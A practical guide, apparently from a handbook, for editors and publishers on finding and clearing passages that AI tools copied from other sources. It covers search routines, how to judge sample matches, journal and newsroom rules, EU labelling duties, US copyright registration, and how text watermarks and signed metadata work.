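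AI-text detectors have become more accurate, but they are no better at finding copied text because they still don't compare the draft with earlier publications. A 2023 test of 14 tools found none with an accuracy above 80% (cited in Sebo, 2025, *Can ChatGPT Recognize Its Own Writing in Scientific Abstracts?*). Chakrabarty and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.04% and a false-negative rate of 0.14% for the version of Pangram in their study.

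A chatbot is a poor substitute for a detector. Sebo showed ChatGPT 100 abstracts that it had written and 100 from medical articles published in 2000, and asked it in two rounds how likely it was to have written each. It misclassified 49% of them in the first round and 47.5% in the second, about as often as a coin toss would. It changed its classification of 67 of the 200 abstracts between rounds.

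### A minimum routine for a small publisher

A publisher with one editor and no subscription can search an 800-word draft in about an hour:

1. Read the draft next to the notes, documents and web pages that the writer saved. This should find Match B and, if the chatbot used the government page, Match C.
2. Search the web for one quoted phrase of eight to ten words from each sentence. Try a second phrase where the wording is unusually polished or specific.
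3. Repeat the search in Google Books for distinctive phrases, especially in fiction, history and memoir.
4. For each factual section, search for the subject without quotation marks and read the first few results next to the draft. This is the best chance of finding a paraphrase if nobody saved the source.
5. Record the date, the search engines, the phrases and every match, including those that seem harmless.

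Searching every sentence of a book by hand takes too long. An 80,000-word manuscript has about 4,000 sentences, which would take 33 hours to search at 30 seconds each. A paid similarity service will usually be cheaper, leaving manual searches for the most important passages and for sources the service doesn't cover.

### A minimum routine for a large publisher

A publisher that handles many drafts can automate most of the work:

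1. Fingerprint every draft and compare it with the retrieved pages, the publisher's archive and its other AI-written drafts.
2. Run a similarity service on every draft and sort the results by the length of each match. An editor should read every match of about 17 words or more, whatever the total percentage. Aerni and colleagues found web matches of that length in only about 2.5% of ordinary model answers, so the extra work should be manageable.
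3. Count how often shorter matches of eight to 16 words appear elsewhere, and read the rare ones. This would leave out Match A but keep a distinctive sentence of the same length.
4. Run a semantic search against the retrieved pages and the most likely outside sources, and have an editor read the closest pairs.
5. Use quoted-phrase searches for newspapers, books and other sources that the similarity service doesn't cover.
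6. Search the final version again if anyone has added or rewritten text.

The publisher should also test the routine on passages whose source it knows. It can take 30 passages from the kinds of source it is most worried about and put them into trial drafts, some exact, some near-verbatim and some paraphrased. The results for each kind of passage will show where the routine is weak. Finding all 30 would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a routine that misses one copied passage in ten would still find all 30 about 4% of the time.

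## Judging each match and clearing the text

A search gives the editor a list of matches but doesn't determine whether the magazine may print them. That depends partly on information that search tools don't have, such as what the magazine's contracts allow and why each passage is in the article.

Deleting the passage is often the quickest solution. If the article loses nothing without it, the editor can cut it and skip the rest of the review. For a passage worth keeping, the editor works through five questions in order:

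1. Where did the wording first appear?
2. Is it protected expression?
3. Is the work still in copyright where the article will appear, and if so, does a licence or contract allow the use?
4. If there is no permission, does an exception such as quotation or fair use fit?
5. Should the passage stay as it is, become a quotation with credit, or wait for a licence, or should the editor rewrite it from the facts or delete it?

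The first step is to find the original source, because it determines whose permission the publisher needs. A search often finds a copy before it finds the original. It can help to search for the sentence that comes before the match on the page, which the original will have but a website that borrowed only the matching passage won't. Dates on web pages are weak evidence, because many sites change them with every update. The Internet Archive saves dated copies of web pages, which can show that a page existed on a certain day.

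Even a passage that is free to use may need credit, to avoid plagiarism.

### Match A, the stock phrase

The draft about flood preparation contains the words "it is always a good idea to seek advice from a professional". Thousands of pages have the same sentence, and no search will show who wrote it first. That doesn't matter here, because both the advice and its wording are so commonplace that nobody can claim copyright in the sentence.

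The editor can keep the matched text without crediting a source, but a good editor might cut it because it doesn't tell the reader which professional to ask or what to ask about.

### Match B, the copied news passage

The 46 words from the newspaper feature (call the paper the *Courier*) read in full:

> The Harlows carried the piano stool upstairs first, because it was the only part of the piano they could save, and the water reached the third stair before midnight. By dawn the sofa had drifted into the hall like a late guest looking for his coat.

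The feature has a reporter's byline, and the editor finds no earlier page with these words. Anyone may report the facts that the house flooded and how high the water came, but the reporter chose which details to tell and in what order, and invented the comparison between the sofa and a guest. The feature is a month old, so it is in copyright, and the magazine has no contract with the *Courier*. The draft prints the words without quotation marks, credit or comment, so no copyright exception is likely to apply, and the passage can't stay as it is.

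A hurried editor might try to fix it with a thesaurus:

> The Harlows took the piano stool upstairs first because it was the only part of the piano they could save. The water reached the third step before twelve. By daybreak the couch had floated into the hallway like a late visitor looking for his jacket.

This version replaces 15 of the 46 words but keeps everything the reporter contributed, including the details, their order, the joke about the piano and the comparison at the end. A court that looks at arrangement, sentence structure and phrasing would see the same passage.

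The swap also worsens the publisher's position. It cuts the longest run of shared words from 46 to five, so the next search may miss the passage, but a reader who knows the feature will still recognize it. And because the editor made the changes with the source on the screen, the magazine can no longer say it copied the passage unknowingly.

To rewrite from the facts, the editor closes the feature and works from a short note, such as "one house, last month, third stair, before midnight". The result might read, "Carry valuables upstairs early. In one house last month, the *Courier* reported, the flood was three steps up the staircase by midnight." The new version uses one fact to support the article's advice. Copyright law doesn't require credit for a fact, but credit shows readers where it came from. The editor should check the fact in the feature before using it, because a model can alter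 a detail while copying the words around it.

The magazine could instead quote the eight words about the third stair, with credit, to show how fast water rises. Or it could ask the *Courier* for a licence, but it would have to wait and perhaps pay for an anecdote that an article on preparation doesn't need.

### Match C, the paraphrased advice

The 180-word paraphrase follows a page of government flood advice point by point. The editor first checks whether the advice is the government's own, because official pages sometimes include text or diagrams from a charity or company, and an open licence may not cover that material.

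The licence permits the use, so the editor doesn't need to decide whether the paraphrase takes any protected expression. That question is debatable, because each piece of advice is a fact or a method that anyone may repeat, but the selection and order of the points could be protected.

The licence may still require credit. Britain's Open Government Licence, for example, allows commercial reuse if the user credits the source, and the permission ends automatically if the user doesn't meet the conditions. A magazine that leaves out the credit could therefore infringe copyright in a text it was otherwise free to use. US copyright law doesn't protect the federal government's own works, so those texts carry no such condition. The magazine should still name the source, because Match C makes up 22.5% of the article and readers would otherwise assume that the magazine had worked out the advice itself.

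The credit also lets readers find the current advice if the government changes it. While comparing the two texts, the editor may notice that the paraphrase is worse than the original. The government page tells people to turn off "the gas, electricity and water", while the draft says "your utilities", and some readers may not think of the water. The licence allows exact copying, so the best solution may be to restore the official wording and credit it.

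### Who should review, and when to call a lawyer

The writer should go through the matches first, because only the writer knows what went into the prompt and which pages were open. Someone else should then judge them, because the writer has a reason to find every match harmless and may sincerely remember a model's sentence as their own. That second person should know the subject and have the authority to hold the article. A blogger who works alone can ask a friend to look at the doubtful passages, or at least come back to them the next day.

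A reviewer who pastes somebody else's unpublished manuscript into a chatbot to get its opinion may break a confidence. The academic publisher John Benjamins warns editors in its *AI policy* that an uploaded manuscript may become training material for the tool. A later model might then memorize the manuscript, which would add to the problem the review was meant to solve.

Most matches don't justify a lawyer's fee. For 46 words that the magazine can easily cut, advice would cost more than the passage is worth. It is worth paying for when:

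- the publisher wants to keep a long or important passage and rely on fair use or another exception
- the source is a poem or song, where two lines can be a large share of the work, or is unpublished
- the editor can't establish who owns the text, or its status differs between countries where the publisher sells
- the match came to light after publication, or the owner has complained

In the last case, the publisher should call the lawyer before replying to the owner. If an indemnity might apply, the publisher may also have to notify the model's provider before agreeing to anything.

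### What to record

The settings and conversation saved during drafting explain how a passage got into the text. The review record adds what the publisher found and decided. For Match B it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Draft | Flood preparation article, 800 words, second version |
| Model | Service, exact model name and version, date of the answer, web search on |
| Prompt | Full text, with the rest of the conversation |
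| Search | "the water reached the third stair before midnight", search engine, date, one result |
| Source | *Courier* feature, reporter's name, publication date, saved copy of the page |
| Decision | Passage deleted, one fact kept with credit |
| Reason | Distinctive wording, in copyright, no licence, not presented as a quotation |
| Reviewer | Name and date |

Some journals already ask authors for part of this. PJOHNS's *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of a Philippine medical journal, requires the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool and version when authors use AI to generate research results. USACH's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a journal policy from the University of Santiago, Chile, asks for the chatbot's name, version and model, and how the author used it. *Ten simple rules for using large language models in science, version 1.0* (Smith, Bello and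 colleagues, 2024) offers a standard form so that authors can document their use in the same way for every journal. These details are about the tool, but for copied text the search results matter at least as much, because they show what the publisher knew when it went to press.

Such a record can help or hurt the publisher in court. If the publisher searched carefully and found nothing, the record supports its claim that it had no reason to suspect infringement. If the editor found Match B, noted the source and printed the passage anyway, the same record is evidence of wilful infringement, so a publisher that keeps records has to act on the matches it records.

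Records should be kept for several years after publicity for the article ends. A US copyright owner has three years to sue, and many courts start counting only when the owner discovers the copy or should have discovered it.

### What the rules require of the person who submits the text

Journals, newsrooms and authors' organizations generally hold the person who submits a text responsible for copied passages, even if a model wrote them.

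In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations, which many medical journals follow (ICMJE update notice, 2026). ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI tools may reuse other people's material, some of it copyrighted, without proper attribution. It makes humans responsible for citing the sources, obtaining any necessary permission and making sure nothing is plagiarized.

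ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* also says that authors should be able to vouch that their paper contains no plagiarism, even in passages that an AI tool wrote. Taken literally, this requires more than anyone can know. An author whose draft contained Match C could run an exact search, find nothing, sign the statement in good faith and be wrong. Journals that want a meaningful assurance could instead ask authors to state which searches they ran and that they dealt with every match they found, since authors can honestly state both.

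The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, took a similar position three years earlier. COPE (2023) holds authors fully responsible for their manuscript, "even those parts produced by an AI tool", and liable for any breach of publication ethics. That liability is professional, so a journal can retract a paper for plagiarism even if the copying was lawful.

Newsroom rules put more weight on facts than on wording. The German news agency dpa (2026) requires every AI-assisted contribution to start from an original that a journalist has created and checked. A journalist must then review and verify each version AI derives from it, such as a summary or an audio script. The rules also cover freelancers, and team leads must make sure freelancers know them. The Associated Press also requires a journalist to review all AI output, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises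 Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026).

Fact-checking will not reliably catch a copied passage, because copied text can be accurate. Every detail in Match B, for example, may be true. Giving the model a journalist's own text to work from should lower the risk, but the model can still add wording from elsewhere.

The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that standard publishing contracts also include a legally binding statement that the text is original to the author. The Guild, an American writers' organization, takes "original" to mean that a human wrote it. On that reading, a publisher may be able to end the contract if a book contains more than a minimal amount of AI text that the author didn't disclose. A search that finds no copied text is no defence, because a passage can be new even if the author didn't write it. In its more recent announcement of updated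 best practices, the Guild is more cautious, saying only that undisclosed AI text "may put a writer in breach".

The Guild advises authors not to let AI write for them, and to put any facts or ideas they take from it into their own words. Smith and colleagues similarly suggested in 2024 that scientists treat a model's text as a third-party source that can inform their own writing but not replace it. They also thought that using such text without attribution would not seem to be plagiarism under most legal definitions, because a model isn't a legal person. That may be right for sentences the model composed, but the *Courier*'s reporter wrote the text in Match B.

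The person who submits a text doesn't always know that a model helped to write it. In 2026, Hachette cancelled the American release of *Shy Girl*, the novel in the title of the Guild's article, after allegations that AI had written it. Its author, Mia Ballard, told the *New York Times* that she hadn't used AI but that someone she had hired to edit the book had. This isn't a known case of copying, but copied text could reach a publisher the same way. Mediabistro describes guidelines that require ghostwriters to check AI text so that they don't hand a client plagiarized material, and require clients to disclose when the notes they supply come from AI. Anyone who passes on AI-assisted text should pass on its record too.

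### A copied book review

On 6 January 2026, the *New York Times* published a review by Alex Preston, a freelance critic and novelist, of Jean-Baptiste Andrea's novel *Watching Over Her*. In late March, a reader told the *Times* that Preston's review resembled the *Guardian*'s August 2025 review of the same book. Preston admitted using an AI tool. The *Times* told the *Guardian*, added an editors' note with a link to the earlier review, and stopped working with Preston. A *Times* spokesperson confirmed the case in TheWrap's *New York Times Cuts Ties With Book Review Writer Over AI Use* (2026).

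According to the editors' note, which appears in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times reportedly published book review of Watching Over Her* (2026), the tool put material from the *Guardian* review into Preston's draft and he "failed to identify and remove" it. Preston told TheWrap that he had improperly used an AI editing tool on a draft he had already written. If so, he started from his own text, much as dpa requires, but that was not enough because the tool added material as well as editing.

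FlowingData's *Writer uses AI in New York Times book review and accidentally plagiarizes* (2026) quotes the *Guardian*'s comparison of its own review with the one in the *Times*, where some of the shared wording had changed slightly. Both reviews describe a character as "lazy" and "Machiavellian", with an extra comma in the *Times*. The *Guardian* called the novel a "song of love to a country of contradictions", and the *Times* called it "a love song to a country of contradictions".

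Because of these changes, some checks would have missed the matches. Searching for the eight words "a love song to a country of contradictions" in quotation marks would not have found the *Guardian* sentence, because its word order is different. Searching for the five words "to a country of contradictions" would have found it, but an editor would normally choose a longer phrase. An editor who read only matches of 17 words or more would have skipped the description of the character.

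Comparing the draft with earlier reviews would very probably have caught the copying. A search for the book's title and the word "review" should find the main ones, and a *Guardian* review is an obvious one to read. Preston could also have compared his draft before and after the tool changed it. Any new sentence of literary judgment would have stood out, since editing didn't require one.

### The workload for 10,000 drafts

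At the rates reported in the 2024 study by Aerni and colleagues, a large publisher with 10,000 drafts would have to judge roughly 250 (2.5%) that contain a match of at least 100 characters. About one of those (0.01% of all drafts) would contain a match of at least 1,000 characters.

The times in this table are assumptions, which a publisher should replace with its own:

| Task | Amount | Time for each | Total |
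|---|---|---|---|
| Judge drafts with a match of 100 characters or more | 250 drafts | 20 minutes | 83 hours |
| Extra work on the longest match, including a lawyer | 1 draft | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Read the three closest pairs from a semantic search | 30,000 pairs | 2 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| Search every draft by hand instead of with software | 10,000 drafts | 1 hour | 10,000 hours |

Judging the exact matches would take one person about two weeks. Looking for paraphrases takes 12 times as long, because the software returns candidates for every draft and most will be false alarms. A publisher with limited time could run the semantic search only on factual articles and compare them only with the pages the model retrieved. This narrower search would still find Match C if the chatbot had used the government page. Searching everything by hand would take nearly six full-time employees a year,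 so it makes sense only for publishers with few drafts.

The estimate could be too high or too low. The study tested models that are now two years old, and newer ones may copy more or less. It also measured single answers, but a writer may build a draft from several. If each draft combines four answers, and the answers are independent, about 960 drafts would contain a match of 100 characters or more, and judging them would take 320 hours. The study's rates also exclude copying from recent web pages, and a similarity service will flag properly credited quotations, which an editor must still check.

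A publisher can correct the estimate early by counting the matches in its first 500 drafts. At a rate of 2.5%, it should find 12 or 13 drafts with a long enough match. If it finds 40, the rate is nearer 8%, and it should plan to judge about 800 drafts instead of 250. This doesn't work for the longest matches because they are too rare. At a rate of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 drafts contain none, so a year without one doesn't show that the risk has gone.

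### What reviewers miss

People tend to be less vigilant when a machine reports no problem. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid didn't flag, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. Monitoring instruments is very different from editing prose, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many copied passages editors will miss. But an editor with a clean similarity report is in much the same position as a participant whose aid gave no alert.

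Smith and colleagues warn that users can overlook false statements in a model's eloquent output because they take good writing as a sign of general quality. Users may overlook copied text for the same reason.

As a precaution, the reviewer can read the draft and mark suspicious passages before opening the report, so that the marks reflect the reviewer's own judgment. Any marked passage that the software didn't flag is worth searching for by hand. The publisher can also occasionally insert a passage it knows to be copied into a draft whose report is clean, to test whether the reviewer notices.

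Even an attentive reviewer can't recognize a text they have never read. An editor who hadn't seen the *Guardian* review had no reason to find "country of contradictions" suspicious, and a reader noticed the resemblance only after the Times review had been out for more than 11 weeks. A publication's readers have together read far more than its editors, so it can easily add to its own checks by providing an easily found address for reports and having someone answer them quickly. However, readers can report copied text only after it is published.

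Time is the hardest limit to get around. Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on 20 media managers, describes human oversight as increasingly under pressure. An hour's review is reasonable for an article that would otherwise take a day to write. For a website that publishes hundreds of generated articles a week, an hour of a reviewer's time could cost more than an article earns. That site can either automate the searches and review only the matches, though this will miss most paraphrases, or publish fewer articles.

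## Labelling and tagging the text

Once the editor has dealt with the matches, the magazine has to decide what to tell readers about how it made the article. It can use labels, which readers see, and tags, which software reads. Either can carry four statements that people often confuse:

| Statement | Example | Bearing on copying |
|---|---|---|
| A machine helped write this | "A chatbot drafted this article" | None |
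| A person checked this | "An editor reviewed this article" | Only if the check included a search for copied passages |
| This passage comes from that source | "Advice on shutting off supplies from the government's flood page" | Often a condition of a licence or a quotation exception |
| This text may be reused on these terms | "You may republish this article with credit" | Covers only text that the publisher has the right to license |

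The source credit matters most for copying. Without it, the magazine could lose its permission to use Match C, the paraphrased government advice.

Labelling text as machine-written is no defence to infringement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that labelling AI content has no effect on whether it infringes copyright. In the United States, a label could be used against the publisher as evidence that it knew a model wrote the text.

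Reuse terms can spread a copied passage further. Suppose the magazine misses Match B, the 46 words from the *Courier*, and invites other websites to republish the article. A website that accepts will print the *Courier*'s words believing it has permission, which the magazine had no right to give.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tag AI output and some publishers to label it. Under Article 50(2), a provider must mark its system's output in a form that software can read, and offer a way to detect the mark. Under Article 50(4), deployers (people and organizations that use AI in their work) must tell readers when AI generated or manipulated a text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Someone who blogs purely as a hobby is not a deployer.

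The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, public security, environmental protection and consumer safety. An article on preparing for floods would almost certainly count, but a fantasy novel would not. A news summary that only the person who asked the chatbot can see would not count either, because nobody has published it.

A magazine outside the EU must follow the rule if it expects people in the EU to read the text. If its employees or freelancers use AI on its behalf and under its control, the magazine is the deployer. A company that commissions an advertisement but doesn't decide whether the agency uses AI is not a deployer. By the same reasoning, a magazine that buys a finished article from a freelancer without knowing that a chatbot wrote it may not be the deployer, and the duty could fall on the freelancer instead.

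An editor can't infer from a tag, or from its absence, whether the words belong to someone else, because the tagging rules use different criteria from copyright law. The Commission treats an AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no tag, although translating a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. A summary needs a tag even if it takes only facts, which anyone may repeat. Output that "merely reproduces existing content" needs no tag. The Commission's examples are playlists and recommendation systems, but the same words could cover a chatbot that prints an existing article unchanged.

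### The exception for reviewed text

A publisher doesn't have to label a text under Article 50(4) if a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it and either a person has reviewed it or an editor has controlled it. This exception covers most of what conventional newspapers and magazines print.

The review must deal with the substance of the text. The European Commission expects reviewers to have relevant knowledge and requires them, at a minimum, to check the facts. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy or ask another AI system to review the article. For example, a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change needs a label if nobody competent has reviewed it.

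These conditions don't require a search for copied passages, so an editor could verify every statement in the flood article, qualify for the exception and still print Match B. If the editor removed every copied passage but didn't check the safety advice, the magazine would still have to label the article.

The exception no longer applies if anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. Late changes can also introduce copied text, as they apparently did in Alex Preston's book review, so the final review and search should both come after the last use of AI.

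The Commission also wants the publisher to make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. A rights holder who recognizes a passage can use those details to complain.

### The dates and the code of practice

The EU amended the AI Act shortly before Article 50 took effect, which has made the dates easy to confuse:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission publishes the code of practice on marking and labelling |
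| 8 July 2026 | The Commission finds the code adequate |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments take effect |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 begins to apply |
| 2 December 2026 | The extra time for tagging by older AI systems ends |
| 2 February 2027 | Providers that signed the code must make their detection tools work together |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave four extra months, for tagging only, to providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August. The law firm Cooley (2026) gives the date it took effect. The guidelines also limit the extra time to tagging, although the web page for the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does not clearly do so. Publishers therefore had to start labelling on 2 August.

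Text published before that date needs no label. If a model wrote an article in July and a magazine published it in September, the rule applies. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Commission's favourable assessment of the code a day later. The code is voluntary, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories on 18 November. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral had signed the part for providers, and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites had signed the part for deployers.

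Signing makes it easier to show compliance but doesn't guarantee it, as the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) points out. Signatories can label text with the Commission's icon or an equivalent of their own. Under the guidelines, the label has to be noticeable when a reader first sees the text, so it belongs at the start of the article, and a sentence in the website's terms of use doesn't count.

### Other labels and declarations

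China has required labels on AI-generated text since 1 September 2025. Providers of AI services must generally add a visible notice at the beginning, end or another suitable point of the text, and a tag in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated text on a platform must declare it, and the platform checks the metadata. A provider may supply text without the visible notice if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling, but the provider must then keep a log for at least six months. Unlike the EU's rules, China's have no exception for text that an editor has reviewed.

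Scholarly journals usually ask authors for more detail. In the *ESR Journals editors' joint statement* by Hamm, Marti-Bonmati and Sardanelli (2024), three European radiology journals require authors to describe how they used AI and encourage them to name the tool, its version and its maker. Like ICMJE, they hold authors responsible for avoiding plagiarism and crediting every source, even in AI-written passages. If a model has copied a sentence from another paper, the author must cite that paper, even if they have named the chatbot.

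An earlier paper, *PaperCard for Reporting Machine Assistance in Academic Writing* (Cho, Cho and Cho, 2023), proposes a standard document in which authors declare how they used AI. Cho and colleagues completed one for their own paper. A standard form makes papers easier to compare and makes it harder for authors to obscure their use of AI with a vague phrase such as "AI-assisted". But the form only declares how the tool was used, so readers still need citations to identify the source of each passage.

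Amazon's self-publishing service has required authors to declare AI-generated text, images and translations since September 2023. Text counts as AI-generated if a model wrote the words, even if the author edited them heavily. Authors don't have to declare using AI to brainstorm or correct their own writing. When Amazon introduced the rule, the declaration went only to the company and did not appear on the book's page.

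The Authors Guild takes the opposite approach with its "Human Authored" mark, launched in January 2025. Authors can put the mark on a book if they declare that a human wrote the text, apart from minor uses of AI such as spelling correction. The Guild relies on the author's word, backed by a licence agreement for the mark. Even an honest declaration doesn't show that the text is original, because people plagiarize too, as some film reviewers in Aerni and colleagues' study did.

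| Scheme | Who makes the statement | Who receives it | What it requires about copied text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(4) | Publisher, unless the exception applies | Readers | Nothing |
| China's labelling rules | Provider and the person who posts the text | Readers and platforms | Nothing |
| European radiology journals | Author | Journal and readers | No plagiarism, and credit for all sources |
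| Amazon | Author or publisher | Amazon | Nothing in the AI declaration itself |
| "Human Authored" | Author | Readers | Nothing beyond human authorship |

Other rules against copying apply to all of these texts. An Amazon author, for example, makes a promise not to infringe anyone's rights, which is separate from the declaration about AI.

### Registering copyright in the United States

Anyone who registers a work with the U.S. Copyright Office must disclose AI-generated material if it is more than trivial. In its March 2023 guidance, the Office told applicants to describe what the human author contributed and exclude the AI-generated part from the claim. They must also exclude substantial passages from earlier works. If an applicant knowingly gives false information, and the Office would have refused the registration had it known the truth, a court can disregard the registration in a later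 lawsuit.

The Office asks because American copyright protects only human authorship. In March 2025, the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a case about a picture for which the applicant had named a machine as the sole author. The court pointed out that much of the Copyright Act makes sense only if authors are human. For example, the Act bases the length of protection on the author's lifespan and lets a surviving spouse inherit certain rights.

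A person who writes a prompt doesn't normally become the author of the answer. The Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with current technology, prompts alone don't give the user enough control over the expression. The same prompt can produce many different texts, and the system determines the wording. The prompt itself may be protected if it is creative enough.

People can still own what they add. In 2024, the Office registered Elisa Shupe's novel *AI Machinations*, written with ChatGPT, but only for how Shupe had selected and arranged the text. Copying the whole book might therefore infringe Shupe's copyright, but copying one of the model's sentences probably would not.

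For the flood article, the magazine could claim copyright in the paragraphs its editor wrote and any creative arrangement of the whole, but not in the chatbot's sentences or the government's advice. It may therefore be unable to use copyright to stop other websites from reprinting large parts of the article, whatever its reuse terms.

"AI text has no copyright" is true only of wording that the model composed itself, so the *Courier* keeps its rights in Match B.

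### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a tag hidden in the choice of words. In a well-known method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, the software works as follows:

1. Before the model picks a token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key. It uses the result to divide the model's vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, in a way that looks random to anyone without the key.
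2. It makes every green token somewhat more probable.
3. The model picks a token as usual, and the software makes new lists for the next one.
4. To test a text later, a detector with the key recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the prompt or the model.

Suppose the model has written "the water reached the third" and that "stair" and "step" are equally likely to come next. If "step" is green and "stair" is red, a typical setting multiplies the odds of "step" by about 7.4, which raises its probability from 50% to 88%. Readers don't notice the change because either word reads naturally.

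A text without a watermark also contains green tokens by chance. The detector therefore calculates how far the count exceeds the number expected:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens tested, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The score z is the number of standard deviations by which G exceeds the count expected by chance.

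In a passage of 200 tokens (about 150 words), with half the vocabulary on the green list, chance alone would give about 100 green tokens. If the detector counts 130, z is (130 − 100) ÷ √50, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 tests. If 13 of only 20 tokens are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 1.3. At least that many green tokens would turn up by chance about 13% of the time, so a short passage gives little evidence.

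Human text dilutes the watermark signal. If those 200 tokens are part of an 800-token article and a person wrote the rest, the detector should find about 430 green tokens, compared with the 400 expected by chance. The z-score falls to 2.1 even though the watermarked passage is unchanged. Paraphrasing and translation can remove the watermark by replacing the words.

Watermarks are weakest where a model copies existing text, because the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step and the software can rarely change which token is chosen. If a red token has a probability of 99% and half of the alternatives are green, the setting in the example lowers it only to about 96%. At those probabilities, Match B, which is about 62 tokens long, would contain about 32 green tokens instead of the 31 expected by chance, and z would be about 0.25. A detector would find no watermark in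 the copied passage even if the rest of the draft had a strong one.

Those small reductions add up over a long passage. If the model has a 99% chance of reproducing each token without the watermark, the watermark lowers the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly from about 60% to about 31%. However, many of the inexact copies may differ from the original by only a word or two. Such differences make a copy harder to find but don't make it lawful.

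Providers have had commercial reasons not to use watermarks. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) cites press reports of an internal OpenAI survey in which about 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added a watermark and a rival did not. Article 50 weakens these reasons in the EU, because competing providers must mark their output too.

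The EU code generally requires several kinds of marking for text in a file that can hold other information, which Slaughter and May call "containerised text". The main two are a hidden watermark and signed metadata, according to the news-media standards body IPTC (2026). Until the providers' detection tools work together, an editor checking a freelancer's draft has to try each provider's tool in turn. Negative results from all of them don't show that a person wrote the draft or that the writing is original.

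### Signed metadata and how it gets lost

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as its author and date. Anyone can normally change it without leaving a trace. C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, adds a digital signature that reveals changes:

1. The software writes a manifest, a list of statements about the file. One might be that a particular AI system generated the text on 3 December 2026.
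2. It calculates a hash of the file's content. Changing even one comma produces a different hash.
3. It adds the hash to the manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate connects the key to the signer, such as the provider.
4. It stores the signed manifest in the file or links the file to it.
5. A reader's software checks the signature, recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

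IPTC considers C2PA the only existing technology that meets the code's description of signed metadata, although the code doesn't name it.

Copying text usually doesn't copy its manifest. If a writer pastes three paragraphs from a signed PDF into an email, the manifest stays in the PDF. Recent versions of the standard also allow a manifest to be embedded in plain text as invisible characters. These may survive pasting, but some programs delete them, and if anyone edits the text, it no longer matches the hash.

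Providers that sign the code promise not to deliberately remove marks from material users enter into their systems, as far as technically possible. They must also forbid users from deliberately removing the marks. Neither commitment helps much when an editor accidentally removes the marks by pasting a draft into the magazine's publishing system.

A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed the file since, but it doesn't prove that the manifest's statements are true. The magazine could sign the flood article with Match B still in it, and every check would succeed.

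### Keeping rights information with a passage

A publisher can attach rights information to a borrowed passage so that later editors know how they may use it. The information should belong to the passage and not only to the article, because one article may contain text on several different terms. For Match C, the entry in the magazine's publishing system might contain:

- the title and address of the government page, and the date the magazine saved it
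- the owner of the text
- the name and version of the licence, with a link
- the required credit
- the changes the magazine made
- any limits on countries, formats or dates

If the magazine turns its flood articles into a book two years later, an editor who sees this entry will know to keep the credit. Without the entry, the editor would have to identify the source again, or might assume that the magazine owned the text.

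The HTML code for a quotation has a field for the source's web address, which browsers don't normally display. Signed metadata can also carry rights information. IPTC interprets the EU code as encouraging publishers to add this information to C2PA manifests, using a format from the Creator Assertions Working Group, which develops ways for creators to describe their work.

All of this information can disappear when someone copies the passage into another system. The visible credit should therefore stay next to the passage, where someone who copies the paragraph is more likely to copy the credit too.

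### Whether people disclose, and how readers react

Disclosure rules are easy to ignore. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Alex Glynn (2024) examined 500 published articles and conference papers that appeared to contain undeclared AI text. Most of the evidence came from phrases typical of a chatbot's replies, such as "as an AI language model". One paper's introduction began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". Almost half of the papers mentioned the date of the chatbot's last update.

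Major academic publishers published about 21% of the 500 papers, and their policies or their journals' instructions required authors to declare AI use. Very few of the papers were later corrected. One journal issued a correction but left the chatbot's sentence about its last update in the article.

Glynn's collection includes only papers whose authors left obvious traces, so it can't show how common undeclared use is. It does show how little some papers are read before publication. If neither the authors nor the journal noticed a chatbot's greeting, they probably wouldn't have noticed a well-written paragraph copied from someone else's article.

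A 2025 report by Brainard, which Radvand and colleagues cite, gives a better indication of the rate. Of 7,177 submitted manuscripts, 36% had at least some AI-generated text in the abstract, but authors disclosed using AI in only 9%. Even if every disclosure came from a manuscript with AI text in its abstract, three-quarters of such manuscripts had no disclosure. The 36% is an estimate based on the text, so some of those manuscripts may have been written without AI.

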